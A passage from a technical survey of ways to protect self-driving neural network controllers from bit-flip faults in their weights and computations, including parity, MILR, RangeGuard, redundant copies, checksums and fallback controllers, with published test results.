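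In tests of nine vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the protected networks stayed reliable with up to about one bit in 100,000 flipped. They tolerated up to 1,000 times as many flips as without protection. DeiT Tiny's accuracy varied about as much at one flip in 50,000 bits with protection as at one in 5 million without it.

The tests left out the top exponent bit because flipping it often produces infinity or NaN. Parity would detect a single flip there too, so the method could help more against random faults than it did in these tests. But parity misses any even number of flips in the same weight, including all the double flips Schmedding and colleagues used in their driving tests.

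Zeroing a weight can also do more harm than the flip. 72% of random single flips hit the mantissa, and any such flip changes the weight less than zeroing does. If the car has a clean copy of the weights, the software could use the parity check only to find the faulty weight, then reload it from the copy.

### Calculating the weights from a layer's inputs and outputs

A layer's output depends on its input and its weights, so someone who knows the input and output can often solve for the weights. Suppose a neuron multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the products. If the inputs 1 and 2 give 0.4, and the inputs 3 and 1 give 0.7, the weights must be 0.2 and 0.1.

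Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020), in *MILR*, use this to repair image classifiers:

1. Generate a fixed set of random-looking inputs, run them through each layer, and compare part of the output with stored values. A mismatch shows that the layer is faulty.
2. Find the faulty layer's correct input and output by calculating forwards from the last stored checkpoint before it and backwards from the next one after it.
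3. Solve the equations for the weights and overwrite the faulty ones.

The second step works only if the other layers between the two checkpoints are undamaged, so MILR can repair at most one layer between each pair of checkpoints. Some layers also don't provide enough equations to solve for all their weights. In the team's digit-reading network, each filter of the third convolution layer has 288 weights but only 100 output positions, each of which gives one equation. For such a filter, MILR uses CRCs to find the wrong weights and can then repair up to 100 of them.

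Ponader and colleagues flipped one bit in 2,000 in a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 32-bit weights. The network kept 16.9% of its fault-free accuracy with SECDED, 80.2% with MILR, and 100% with both. MILR can also restore weights in which all 32 bits are wrong. This matters for encrypted memory, where a single uncorrected flip can scramble several weights during decryption.

A backup copy seems better for a car, though. For the digit-reading network, MILR stores 6.81 megabytes of extra data, while a complete copy of the weights takes 6.68 megabytes. Ponader and colleagues point out that a copy alone can't detect errors, but a few kilobytes of checksums would solve this. Copying weights is also simpler than solving equations and introduces no rounding errors.

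### Protecting a number's range with RangeGuard

RangeGuard, by Ko and colleagues, repairs damaged values approximately. It uses the check data already available in GPU memory, 16 bits for every 256-bit block. Repairing a fully corrupted 32-bit value exactly can take at least 64 check bits. RangeGuard instead protects a 4-bit label for the value's range, which takes only 8 check bits.

When the processor writes a block of eight 32-bit values, the memory controller does the following:

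1. It assigns each value to one of 16 numerical ranges and gives it that range's 4-bit label.
2. It calculates four check symbols, each 4 bits long, from the eight labels.
3. It stores the original values and the 16 check bits, and discards the labels.

When the processor reads the block, the controller reverses the process:

1. It works out the eight labels again from the values now in memory.
2. It uses the check symbols to find any wrong labels and restore the correct ones.
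3. It replaces each value that had a wrong label with a representative number from the correct range. All other values pass through unchanged.

The check symbols come from a Reed–Solomon code, which treats each label as a single symbol, so a wrong label counts as one error however many of its bits are wrong. Each wrong label has two unknowns, its position and its correct value. Four check symbols provide four equations, enough to solve for two wrong labels. The controller can therefore repair two 32-bit values even if all 64 of their bits are damaged.

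A second version uses 8-bit labels and two 8-bit check symbols. It can repair only one 32-bit value per block, but its ranges are narrower, so the replacement is usually closer to the original.

### What the repaired value looks like

Ko and colleagues give an example with four ranges for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits as a 32-bit float:

| Original magnitude | Replacement |
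|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 8 |

If a weight of 0.05 becomes 1.7 × 10^37, its label changes from the first range to the last. The controller restores the first label and returns 0.5, an error of 0.45. Setting the weight to zero would leave an error of only 0.05. If the weight instead becomes 0.8 or −0.05, it stays in the first range and the controller doesn't detect the change, because this table uses only the exponent.

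Nearly all trained weights are below 2, so with this table RangeGuard would catch little more than flips in the top exponent bit, which a software range check can also catch. RangeGuard has a clearer advantage for activations stored in memory, because it can distinguish a number that was originally large from a small one that became large through a fault, while a clamp checks only the current value.

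The table suits the tested language models, whose values mostly lie between −12 and 12. Accuracy fell sharply when Ko and colleagues built the table for a much narrower or wider spread of values. A driving controller would probably need its own table, with more ranges near zero.

### Tests of RangeGuard

Ko and colleagues simulated a billion faults of each type in single memory blocks. The table shows how often each method repaired the damage. RangeGuard's repairs are approximate, and its figures also count harmless errors that left values within their range.

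| Damage in one block | HBM3's built-in codes | VAPI | RangeGuard, 8-bit labels | RangeGuard, 4-bit labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flip | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 16 neighbouring bits | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 32 neighbouring bits | 0.003% | almost 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two separate flips | 4.9% | 100% | 94.5% | 100% |
| One flip and up to 32 bits elsewhere | 0% | almost 0% | 75.1% | 100% |

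The HBM3 codes detected nearly all the errors they couldn't repair, so a car with a clean copy could still reload the block. RangeGuard's advantage is that it can continue without waiting for a reload.

They also injected a mixture of these faults, from single-bit flips to 32-bit errors, into the weights and activations of ResNet-50 and two Llama language models. ResNet-50 labelled photographs, and the Llama models answered multiple-choice science questions.

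| Network | Fault rate where unprotected accuracy fell sharply | Highest fault rate with near-normal accuracy under RangeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 bit in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 million |

The language models are more fragile at a given fault rate partly because they contain and compute more numbers, so more bits flip in each test. But individual flips can also be very harmful. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, Ko and colleagues flipped only the top exponent bit, with an average of 1.5 flips per test. In 10 tests out of 100, the model then did little better than guess, so roughly one such flip in 15 was enough. OpenPilot's newer controller also contains a transformer, but a much smaller one. Nobody appears to have tested RangeGuard on a driving network.

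### What RangeGuard costs

RangeGuard needs no extra memory in a GPU that already has the 16 check bits, but it needs a new memory controller. The larger version, with 8-bit labels, adds about 88,000 transistors, a tiny part of a modern GPU. Reading memory takes one clock cycle longer. In simulations of 11 programs on a GPU, this slowed processing by 0.008% on average and by less than 0.05% in the worst case.

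The controller stores several range tables for different number formats and spreads of values. The operating system marks each region of memory with a tag in four unused bits of the address, and the tag selects the right table. Another tag selects an ordinary code such as SECDED for data such as program instructions, which are useless unless repaired exactly.

SECDED exactly repairs a single flipped sign bit in a weight, but RangeGuard's exponent-only table does not detect it. HBM3 avoids this problem because it repairs single flips inside the memory chip. In a car whose memory chips don't do this, replacing SECDED with RangeGuard could weaken protection against the most common faults.

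### Checking a network's outputs with another network

A second, much smaller network can check the main network's outputs for signs of corrupted weights. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) builds such a network for image classifiers. A classifier gives each possible label a score, and similar labels tend to get similar scores. If a digit classifier labels a picture as a 7 but also gives an unusually high score to 6, which looks little like a 7, a corrupted weight may be responsible.

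To train the supervisor, Cano-Páez and colleagues flipped single bits in the classifier's parameters and recorded its scores and whether its label was still correct. They used a 16-bit fixed-point format for the flips, so no weight could become larger than about 32. The classifier needed no changes or retraining, and the supervisors increased the number of parameters by only 0.3% to 1.1%.

Across five classifiers, the supervisors detected 91% to 95% of the wrong labels and raised false alarms on 2.6% to 12% of the correct ones. At 30 frames per second, that would be 46 to 216 false alarms a minute. Cano-Páez and colleagues recommend reloading the parameters and running the network again after an alarm, but a car couldn't do this so often. It could instead run a checksum test after an alarm, or wait for alarms on several frames in a row.

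The method would be hard to use on a controller like Dave, which outputs a single number and has no other scores to compare it with. Supercombo has 6,609 outputs, so a supervisor could check them against each other, for example by learning how the planned path normally relates to the lane lines. No one seems to have tried this with corrupted weights.

### A network that repairs its own weights

*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* describes how to estimate a damaged weight from the others in its row. Training pushes each row of weights to follow a combination of up to 32 fixed wave patterns, so a bit flip stands out like a spike on a smooth curve.

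To repair a row, the software approximates it with the wave patterns and measures how far each weight is from the approximation. If a few weights are much further away than the rest, it repeats the approximation without them and replaces them with the new estimates. The network repairs the sums in its hidden layers in the same way.

The test networks were small, with 18,000 to 70,000 parameters, and predicted values such as house prices and the remaining life of jet engines. About a third of the simulated particle strikes flipped several neighbouring bits. The self-healing networks tolerated about twice as many flips as unprotected ones before their error rose by 5%, and those protected by SECDED tolerated 1.62 times as many. When only 10% of strikes flipped several bits, SECDED did better.

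In one test, the repair flagged 9.1% of fault-free rows, although this raised the network's error by only 0.5%. It detected most flips in the sign bit but very few in the next bit down. The special training increased the fault-free error by 0.3% in the median case and by 11.8% in the worst. An engineer can't add the method to a network that is already trained.

The extra computation is a bigger obstacle for a car. If the software repairs the weights once every 256 frames, a typical layer needs 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an unprotected one. At that ratio, the object detector in the earlier time budget would take about 64 milliseconds per image instead of 25.5, nearly twice the time available. Repairing the weights on every frame would raise the ratio to about 130.

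The method's developers call it "unmotivated for benign aerospace and terrestrial use". They estimate that an aircraft computer would collect four flips per 10 million bits in 10,000 hours at cruising altitude. That is less than a thousandth of the level at which the most sensitive unprotected network became 5% worse.

### Protecting only the most important weights

In very large networks, an engineer may want to protect only some of the weights. Gao and colleagues estimate that full parity protection for a robot controller with 7 billion 8-bit weights would take about 0.9 gigabytes. They tested whether guarding a small share of the weights would stop an attacker. They assumed the guarded weights couldn't be changed at all and let the attacker choose new targets among the rest.

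One study protected a single early layer, which holds 3.1% of the weights, in a controller that outputs its movements directly. Each result comes from 30 simulated attempts at a task, and the undamaged controller succeeded 90% of the time.

| Guarded weights | Success after 3 selected flips | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| One early layer (3.1%) | 80% | 83% | 60% |
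| Random selection (3.0%) | 10% | not tested | not reported |

The choice of which weights to guard clearly mattered, and it wasn't obvious in advance. In a test on recorded frames, guarding only the part of the network that produces the movements, which holds 2.3% of the weights, didn't increase the number of flips an attacker needed. The 60% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 30 attempts, so the true rate could be from about 41% to 77%.

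The same approach failed in a controller called π0, which refines each movement in ten steps. π0 was harder to attack even without protection, but guarding 14% of the weights in the part that generates movements didn't stop the attack, which moved to other weights. An engineer would therefore have to repeat the search for important weights on every new design.

LBC and Supercombo are small enough to avoid this problem. Protecting all of LBC's 32-bit weights with SECDED takes about 11 megabytes, so there is little reason to leave any unprotected.

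Guarding a few important weights does almost nothing against random faults. A random fault hits one of LBC's 500 top-ranked weights only once in about 42,500 cases. It makes more sense to guard the top exponent bit of every weight. This bit is one in 32, or 3.1% of the data, and flips in it may cause most of the hazards from faults in ordinary weights.

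## Duplicating computation and falling back to another controller

The processor can still make a mistake while multiplying weights that are protected in memory. The most direct way to catch such a mistake is to do the calculation more than once and compare the answers.

### Two copies and three copies

If two copies of the network give different answers, something went wrong, but the difference doesn't show which copy is right. Triple modular redundancy uses three copies so that the software can take a majority vote and keep driving.

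Healthy copies don't always give the same answer, because processors may add the same products in different orders, which changes the rounding. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* makes a similar point about camera-based object detection, where several slightly different results can all be correct. For a steering angle, the software can take the median of the three answers. If the copies output 2.0°, 2.1° and −46°, the car steers at 2.0°. A single faulty copy cannot push the median outside the range of the two healthy answers.

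Running the network twice on one processor exceeds the frame-time budget given earlier, so full duplication usually needs a second processor. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) report in *HarDNN* that Tesla's Full Self-Driving computer has two fully redundant chips, along with redundant power and control logic. Their source is a 2019 article in The Verge, so the design may have changed since. They don't describe what the car does if the chips' outputs differ.

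### Why each copy needs its own weights

If two copies of the network read the same corrupted weight, both calculate the same wrong steering angle, and comparing their outputs reveals no fault. A vote among three such copies would unanimously select the wrong angle. In the tests by Esposito and colleagues, triple computation removed the damage from weight faults only because each run had its own copy of the weights.

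A second set of weights for LBC takes another 85 megabytes. The copies must also start out correct, because two copies loaded from the same damaged file would produce the same errors. A checksum on the file prevents this.

Two copies of the network are almost as useful as three if each has its own weights and checksum. When the outputs differ, the software checks both sets of weights. If one set fails the check, the car follows the other copy and reloads the damaged weights. If both pass, the fault was probably in the arithmetic, and a temporary fault will usually be gone by the next frame.

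A single cause can still affect both copies. *SafeDM*, which describes a hardware monitor for pairs of processor cores, gives the example of a brief voltage drop, which can cause the same error in both cores if they are in identical states. A permanent defect has a similar effect if both runs use the same broken multiplier on the same numbers.

In *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems*, Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues write that ISO 26262 requires independent redundancy for the most critical functions. The preferred solution is a pair of cores that run the same program in step but with some difference between them, such as a short delay. GPUs don't have this built in, so *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* (2023) uses software to make two runs on one GPU differ, so that a single fault doesn't cause the same error in both.

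Another option is to use different networks. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) describes voting among several versions of a model, so that a majority of healthy versions outvotes a faulty one. The versions don't share weights, so one corrupted weight affects only one vote. But healthy steering networks can disagree by several degrees on the same picture, so the comparison has to allow differences of that size and will miss faults with smaller effects.

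### Duplicating only the most vulnerable parts

HarDNN duplicates only the feature maps in which an error is most likely to change the network's output. It gives each map a vulnerability score:

vulnerability = chance that a fault starts in the map × chance that the fault changes the output

Mahmoud and colleagues set the first factor equal to the map's share of the network's multiplications. They estimate the second by injecting errors into the map and measuring how much each one changes the classifier's loss, which reflects its confidence in the correct label. Counting wrong labels instead takes more injections, about ten times as many for ResNet50, because most errors don't change the label.

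A map's share of the multiplications also determines how much computation it takes to duplicate. Suppose one map does 4% of the multiplications and 1% of its errors change the output, while another does 1% of the multiplications and 4% of its errors change the output. They are equally vulnerable, but duplicating the second takes a quarter as much computation. When computation is limited, an engineer should start with the maps whose errors most often change the output.

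To protect a map, the software duplicates its kernel, calculates the map twice and compares the results. It can compare them while the next layer is running. If the results differ, the software raises an alarm but doesn't correct the error.

On average, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of a network's vulnerability. In SqueezeNet, duplication covered 90% of the errors with less than 30% more multiplications. In the other networks, the percentage of errors covered also exceeded the percentage of added computation, but in many of them by a smaller margin.

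These tests used image classifiers and arithmetic faults, and assumed that ECC protects the weights. If the two copies of a kernel are stored separately in memory, the comparison should also catch a corrupted weight in either copy. For Dave or LBC, an engineer would have to rank the maps by how far an error moves the steering angle or the waypoints, because these networks don't output a class label.

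An engineer can also duplicate just the last layer, which Ranger can't protect. To cover weight faults as well, the second calculation needs its own copy of the layer's weights. This copy is small in both Dave and LBC.

### Checksums on the arithmetic

A layer can also check its multiplications without repeating them. This works because multiplying an input by each of two kernels and adding the results gives the same answer as multiplying it by the kernels' sum.

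For the input [1, 2] and the kernels [3, 1] and [2, 4], the correct outputs are 5 and 10, which add up to 15. Multiplying the input by the sum of the kernels, [5, 5], also gives 15. If a fault changes the second output from 10 to 12, the outputs add up to 17, so the software detects an error of 2.

A second checksum finds the faulty output. Multiplying each kernel by its position, 1 or 2, before adding them gives [7, 9] and a checksum of 25. Weighting the actual outputs the same way gives 5 + 2 × 12 = 29, which is 4 too high. Dividing 4 by the error of 2 gives 2, so the second output is wrong, and subtracting the error from 12 corrects it.

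Zhao, Di and colleagues (2020), in *FT-CNN*, apply this idea to convolution layers. Their software checks every layer with a fast test that only detects errors. If the test finds an error, the software tries a simple repair and then slower ones. It can also recompute the layer.

Unlike two copies with shared weights, this method can catch a corrupted weight, because the software calculates the sum of the kernels before the car starts driving. If a 4 in the second kernel later becomes an 8, that kernel's output rises from 10 to 18, and the total of the separate outputs no longer matches the 15 computed with the stored sum. The software can then reload the weights. If it instead recalculated the sum from the current weights on every frame, the sum would include the corrupted weight and the totals would match.

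The checks increased running time by less than 4% for AlexNet and less than 8% for YOLOv2, with VGG-19 and ResNet-18 in between. An older checksum method for matrix multiplication increased it by 28% to 61% for the same four networks. Zhao, Di and colleagues attribute the larger increase to the small, irregular matrices in convolution layers.

The experiments processed 64 images at a time on a supercomputer's CPUs, and one check covered all 64. A car has to process each frame as it arrives, so the check amounts to one extra kernel per layer. In a layer with 64 kernels, that adds about 1.6% more multiplications, plus the work of adding up the outputs. Running times on a car's processor could be quite different.

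The checks cover only convolution layers, so they miss errors that start in pooling or fully connected layers. With floating-point numbers, the software also has to accept small mismatches from rounding, so it will miss some mantissa flips with small effects. The software should raise an alarm unless the mismatch is within the allowed limit, so that it also catches a NaN.

### Giving alternate frames to two copies

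A car can compare two copies of its controller without doubling the computation if each copy processes only half of the camera frames. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called DiverseAV that runs both copies on the same processor, sending even-numbered frames to one and odd-numbered frames to the other.

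Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so healthy copies should give similar commands. But in recordings of real driving, a median of 8 of the 24 bits that encode a pixel's colour changed from one frame to the next. A permanent defect in the processor will therefore usually corrupt the two copies differently, even though both use the faulty part.

The software compares the copies' steering, throttle and brake commands and averages the differences over a few frames, so a single sudden change doesn't set off an alarm. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds the largest difference seen in fault-free training drives. That limit varies with the car's motion, because a difference that is normal during hard braking may be suspicious at a steady speed.

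Jha, Cui and colleagues tested a three-camera version of LBC in CARLA at 40 frames per second. In the three scenarios, the vehicle ahead braked hard, another vehicle cut in, or two vehicles collided in front of the car. The researchers injected temporary and permanent faults into the GPU's calculations and called a fault dangerous if it caused a crash or moved the car at least 2 metres from its normal path.

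They also tested two complete copies on separate processors, and a single copy whose commands they compared with its own previous ones:

| System | Dangerous faults detected | Share of alarms caused by dangerous faults | Processors | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, alternate frames | 87% | 87% | Same | Double |
| Two copies, all frames | 84% | 18% | Double | Double |
| One copy | 52% | 17% | Same | Same |

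Only 37 of about 3,000 runs with GPU faults were dangerous, so the true detection rate for alternate frames could be anywhere from about 73% to 94%. For most detected faults, the alarm came well over a second before the crash.

In full duplication, both copies see the same frames and normally give almost identical commands, so the training drives produced very tight limits. Many harmless faults exceeded those limits and raised alarms. Looser limits would probably prevent many of these alarms, so the low figure for full duplication doesn't show that it is a worse design.

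DiverseAV raised no false alarms in 150 fault-free drives, but each drive lasted only 30 to 60 seconds. That is at most two and a half hours of driving, so the true rate could still be more than one false alarm an hour. Arithmetic faults are so rare that even at one false alarm per thousand hours, false alarms would far outnumber real faults.

Each copy receives only every other frame. In the fault-free drives, this moved the car less than 50 centimetres from its usual path and caused no collisions. It could be a bigger problem for Supercombo, which compares consecutive frames and carries information forward in its recurrent layer. Other vehicles would appear to move twice as far between frames, so the network might need retraining.

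Jha, Cui and colleagues didn't test weight faults because they assumed that ECC protects the memory. But GPU memory use doubled from 198 to 396 megabytes, which suggests that each copy has its own weights. If so, a flipped weight would affect only one copy, and the comparison should detect the fault if the commands differ by more than the limit. Until it does, the unaffected copy would still give every second command, which should roughly halve the drift from a constant steering error.

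### Comparing coverage and cost

Chen and colleagues compare Ranger with six other ways to protect a network from arithmetic faults. Coverage is the share of silent data corruptions (SDCs) that a method detects or prevents.

| Method | Coverage | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies with a vote | 100% | 200% |
| Duplicating selected feature maps (HarDNN) | about 60% | 30% |
| Detecting unusually large values | 99.5% | 74.48% |
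| A trained error corrector | 66.95% | 0.95% |
| Replacing ReLU with tanh | 31.54% | 0% |
| Checksums on convolutions (FT-CNN) | 29.98% | below 8% |
| Ranger | 97.05% | 0.53% |

Ranger is a less obvious choice than it looks in the table because the rows are hard to compare. Its 97.05% is the result for the six image classifiers. Its coverage was 98% for Comma.ai but only 64% for the original Dave.

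FT-CNN's 29.98% coverage is an estimate. Zhao, Di and colleagues injected errors only into convolution layers, so Chen and colleagues scaled the coverage by the share of faults that would fall in those layers. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues injected faults into the output values of all kinds of operations. If each value is equally likely to be hit, a ReLU output that takes one comparison counts as much as a convolution output that takes hundreds of multiplications. In a real processor, far more arithmetic faults should occur in the convolutions, so FT-CNN's coverage is probably much higher than 30%.

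HarDNN's row is also less favourable than its best published result, which was 90% coverage of SqueezeNet with similar overhead. The original study of the method that detects unusually large values didn't report its overhead, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version to measure it.

The overhead column lists multiplications for HarDNN, measured running time for FT-CNN, and arithmetic operations for Ranger, so the figures are not directly comparable. When Chen and colleagues timed Ranger on GPUs, it raised the average time per image from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. This 2.4% increase is more than four times the figure in the table, though still low.

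Unlike methods that correct the output, HarDNN only detects errors, so a car that uses it also needs either time to repeat the calculation or another controller that can take over.

None of the rows applies to corrupted weights. Three copies that share weights would cover none of these faults, but FT-CNN should detect most of the large ones in convolution layers.

The coverage a car needs depends on its processor. Zhao, Di and colleagues cite a neutron-beam test in which the object detector YOLO had up to 96 FIT of SDCs on an Nvidia Tegra X1 chip. If all of these were dangerous, a protection would need to cover about 90% of them to reach the ASIL D target of 10 FIT. Ranger's result for classifiers would meet that target, but its result for Dave would leave about 35 FIT.

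### OpenPilot's alerts

OpenPilot can return control to the driver when it detects a problem. Schmedding and colleagues recorded its alerts in tests with double bit flips in Supercombo's weights, and fault-free drives produced no alerts.

| Alert | Random weights | Top 500 weights | Top 50 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner can't find a workable path | 19.8% | 10.88% | 4.01% |
| Communication error | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
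| Steering at its limit | 1.9% | 2.98% | 3.85% |
| All cases where the driver got control back | 21.4% | 21.0% | 18.3% |

The planner error, the most common alert, occurs when the planning software can't turn the network's outputs into steering and speed commands the car could follow. The software then releases control, often before the car has done anything dangerous.

This alert became rarer as the faults became more harmful. With the top 50 weights, it appeared in only 4% of runs, although hazards were about nine times as common as with random weights. This is probably because the planner rejects impossible paths but accepts a smooth path into the next lane. To catch such a path, the software would need to compare it with other outputs, such as the lane lines.

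The alerts don't account for all the handovers. With the top 50 weights, they add up to about 8% of runs, but the driver got control back in 18.3%. Schmedding and colleagues don't explain what triggered the other handovers.

A handover also takes time. Jha, Cui and colleagues cite an average braking reaction time of 0.82 seconds for human drivers, and a driver who isn't watching the road will need longer. At 54 km/h, a car whose wheels stay 3 degrees off course for 0.82 seconds drifts about 1.5 metres, enough to leave its lane.

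### What a driverless car can do after an alarm

With LBC there is no driver to take over, so the car needs another way to keep driving, or at least to stop safely.

A second computer running the same network preserves the most driving ability, provided it has its own copy of the weights and its own power supply. The car can switch to it as soon as a checksum shows that the first computer's weights are corrupted. If the two computers' outputs disagree for several frames and neither computer's checks detect a fault, the car should stop because it can't determine which output is correct.

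A simpler controller is easier to protect. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, use the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a · (1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²)

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed and s* the desired gap, which grows when the car is going fast or closing in on the vehicle ahead. The formula has only a few fixed settings, so the software could store several copies of each and check them on every frame. ARGUS adds a route planner that steers around obstacles.

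ARGUS predicts where the network's planned path will take the car over the next three seconds. If enough recent predictions show a collision or a missed stop signal, or if the car has been stuck for some time, the simpler controller takes over. The network regains control once enough consecutive predictions show no hazard.

Wang and colleagues tested ARGUS with three driving networks on 220 short simulated routes full of hazards. It cut collisions from 8–11 per kilometre to 4–5, which is still far too many for the backup to count as a safe fallback. The backup's settings also allow braking at 20 metres per second squared, about twice what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road.

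None of these tests included flipped bits, and ARGUS would need changes to handle them. It doesn't treat leaving the lane as a hazard in itself, although every hazard in LBC's fault tests began that way. It also relies on another neural network to locate nearby vehicles, and a corrupted weight in that network could make it miss one. Before returning control to the driving network, the software should check that network's weights, because a damaged network may look safe on a straight road and fail again at the next bend.

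*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a full-size driverless race car that can switch to a more reliable data source, block an unsafe action or stop, depending on the fault. Its software modules also send a regular signal, or heartbeat, to show that they are running. The heartbeat catches a crashed program but not a corrupted weight, because a network with a corrupted weight keeps sending commands on time.

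A car still has to steer while it brakes to a stop. At 54 km/h, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 3 seconds and 22.5 metres. If the damaged network keeps the wheels 1 degree off course, the car ends up about 1.6 metres to the side, and a 3-degree error puts it almost 5 metres to the side. The backup therefore has to take over the steering as well as the brakes. It could follow the last path the network planned before the fault, but it would also need a working sensor to avoid anything that moves into that path.

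## Testing the protected controller in simulated driving

Engineers have to let a protected network drive to find out whether the protection keeps the car on the road. Schmedding and colleagues did this in the CARLA simulator, using Ranger to protect the LBC driving network. Theirs appears to be the only published test of range restriction in which the protected network drives a simulated car.

### Ranger on LBC

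The researchers recorded the bounds while the fault-free network drove in cloudy weather, the easiest of their conditions, and added clamps at selected points, such as after convolution layers. They then flipped two bits in one of the 500 top-ranked weights at a time. The car drove on a curved road, on a straight road and through a turn at an intersection, in cloudy, rainy, wet and sunset conditions.

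Ranger helped on all three routes and in all four conditions. Schmedding and colleagues call the improvement in cloudy weather significant, but their text gives no percentages for individual routes or conditions.

Ranger could be less effective outside cloudy weather for two reasons. Rain or a low sun may push fault-free activations above the bounds recorded in cloudy weather. Bad weather may also leave the car less room for any remaining error. Yang's *Reliable Operation of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that, in fault tests by the same research group, bad weather led to more red-light violations and sharp turns led to more crashes. Fault-free drives with Ranger switched on would help separate the two causes, but the study reports none.

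The paper also reports no drives in which Ranger was tested against random faults. Without protection, 5.9% of random double bit flips caused a hazard. The rate with Ranger is unknown, so a car maker can't tell from this test how often a protected car would fail.

### Early layers and output layers

Schmedding and colleagues also tested Ranger on the four corrupted versions of LBC mentioned earlier:

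| Layer with the fault | Crossed a lane line, no Ranger | With Ranger | Accident, no Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 92.5% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 53.3% | 32.7% | 84.7% | 78.4% |

Ranger completely removed the effect of the first two faults and barely helped with the other two. Schmedding and colleagues explain that layers 37 and 38 are at the end of the network, where the clamped value becomes the output and is still far from correct.

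The weight counts suggest that these are output layers. LBC's trunk is ResNet34, a standard image network with 36 convolution layers and 21,267,648 weights. The study lists 40 convolution layers and 21,268,928 weights for LBC. The four extra layers and 1,280 extra weights fit one output layer per command branch, each connecting 64 feature maps to five waypoints. Layers 37 and 38 would then belong to different branches and run side by side, so the difference in their accident rates would not be due to depth.

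A fault in the trunk leaves the network with plenty of uncorrupted information. In ResNet34, layer 10 produces 128 feature maps and layer 30 produces 512. A flipped weight corrupts one feature map in its layer, Ranger limits that map's values to the normal range, and the following layers combine it with all the others.

In an output layer, a bit flip corrupts the heatmap that sets a waypoint. Suppose the flip makes one weight so large that its feature map dominates the other 63. Without a clamp, the waypoint moves to the average position of that map's values. With a clamp, most of the heatmap's cells reach the same bound, and the waypoint moves to the middle of those cells. The size of the values is not the main problem, because the waypoint formula divides by the heatmap's total. Both positions are ordinary points in the image, but neither depends on where the road goes.

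Accidents were more common than lane crossings in the last two rows. The study counts a lane crossing only when the car enters a neighbouring lane, so in accidents without a lane crossing, the car probably hit something at the roadside. For layer 38, Ranger cut lane crossings by 39% but accidents by only 7%, so counting only lane crossings would have greatly overstated its benefit.

Even that 7% may be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing 84.7% from 78.4% would take about 590 drives with each version, and Schmedding and colleagues don't say how many they ran.

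Wan and colleagues found a similar weak point in 2021 when they flipped bits in an unprotected drone controller, one layer at a time. The final layer, which chooses the drone's movement, was the most vulnerable. The first two convolution layers were the most resilient, because the ReLU and max pooling after them discard many wrong values. The drone's 16-bit fixed-point weights couldn't become extremely large, which may be why it tolerated faults in early layers that crashed the unprotected LBC.

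The output layers are easy to protect by other means. Only about one random fault in 16,600 hits any of their 1,280 weights, and storing three copies of those weights takes 15 kilobytes.

The four faults leave much untested. The weight count omits three upsampling layers between the trunk and the branches, so nobody knows whether Ranger works there. All the results come from one network in one simulator. Schmedding and colleagues tried only clamping. Zeroing did better against weight faults in image classifiers but has not been tested on LBC.

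### Other protected controllers

The closest closed-loop test of zeroing comes from *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which studied an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. A language model with 7.9 billion parameters plans the subtasks, and a controller with 61 million parameters picks each action from the camera view. The paper's chip design sets any result outside the valid 8-bit range to zero.

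With one bit in 100,000 flipped in the planner's results, zeroing raised the success rate from 0% to 85% for making a wooden pickaxe and from 0% to 83% for a stone one. In the controller, zeroing raised these success rates by as much as 73 and 48 percentage points, respectively. The extra circuits used 0.08% of the chip's area and 0.10% of its power.

Zeroing didn't catch errors within the normal range. At a supply voltage low enough to make the unprotected agent fail almost every time, zeroing restored an average of 71% of the fault-free success rate. Also changing the planner's weights to spread out unusually large activations raised this to 97%.

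These were all arithmetic errors, and Xie and colleagues assumed that ECC protects the memory. They didn't compare zeroing with clamping. The results show that zeroing can work when a network's outputs affect its next inputs, but they don't show that it would help LBC with a corrupted weight.

Drone tests do include weight faults. In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) put such faults in controllers that several drones had trained together. The weight-range check from the 2021 drone study made the average flight before a collision 1.4 times as long. In a simpler maze task, it raised the success rate by a factor of up to 3.3. The check added less than 2.7% to the running time.

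They also estimated how triple redundancy would affect the drone's flight. The extra hardware adds weight and uses power, so the drone flies more slowly. Compared with the range check, triple redundancy shortened the safe flight distance by 9.3% on a larger drone and by 87.8% on a small DJI Spark. The weight of another computer would hardly affect a car, but the example shows why a test should include the side effects of a protection.

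*MAVFI* (2021) tested error detection and recovery on drones that use separate perception, planning and control programs. In the most crowded of four environments, faults lowered the success rate by 9.7%. A statistical detector prevented up to 89.6% of the failures, and an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce normal data, prevented up to 100%. Faults also made the slowest flights 63% to 93% longer, which the success rate doesn't measure, and both detectors brought many of these flights closer to their normal length.

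### A fuller test

An engineer who wants to know whether a protection is safe to use in a car could test it as follows:

1. Drive without faults and with the protection on, including in weather that wasn't used to set the bounds.
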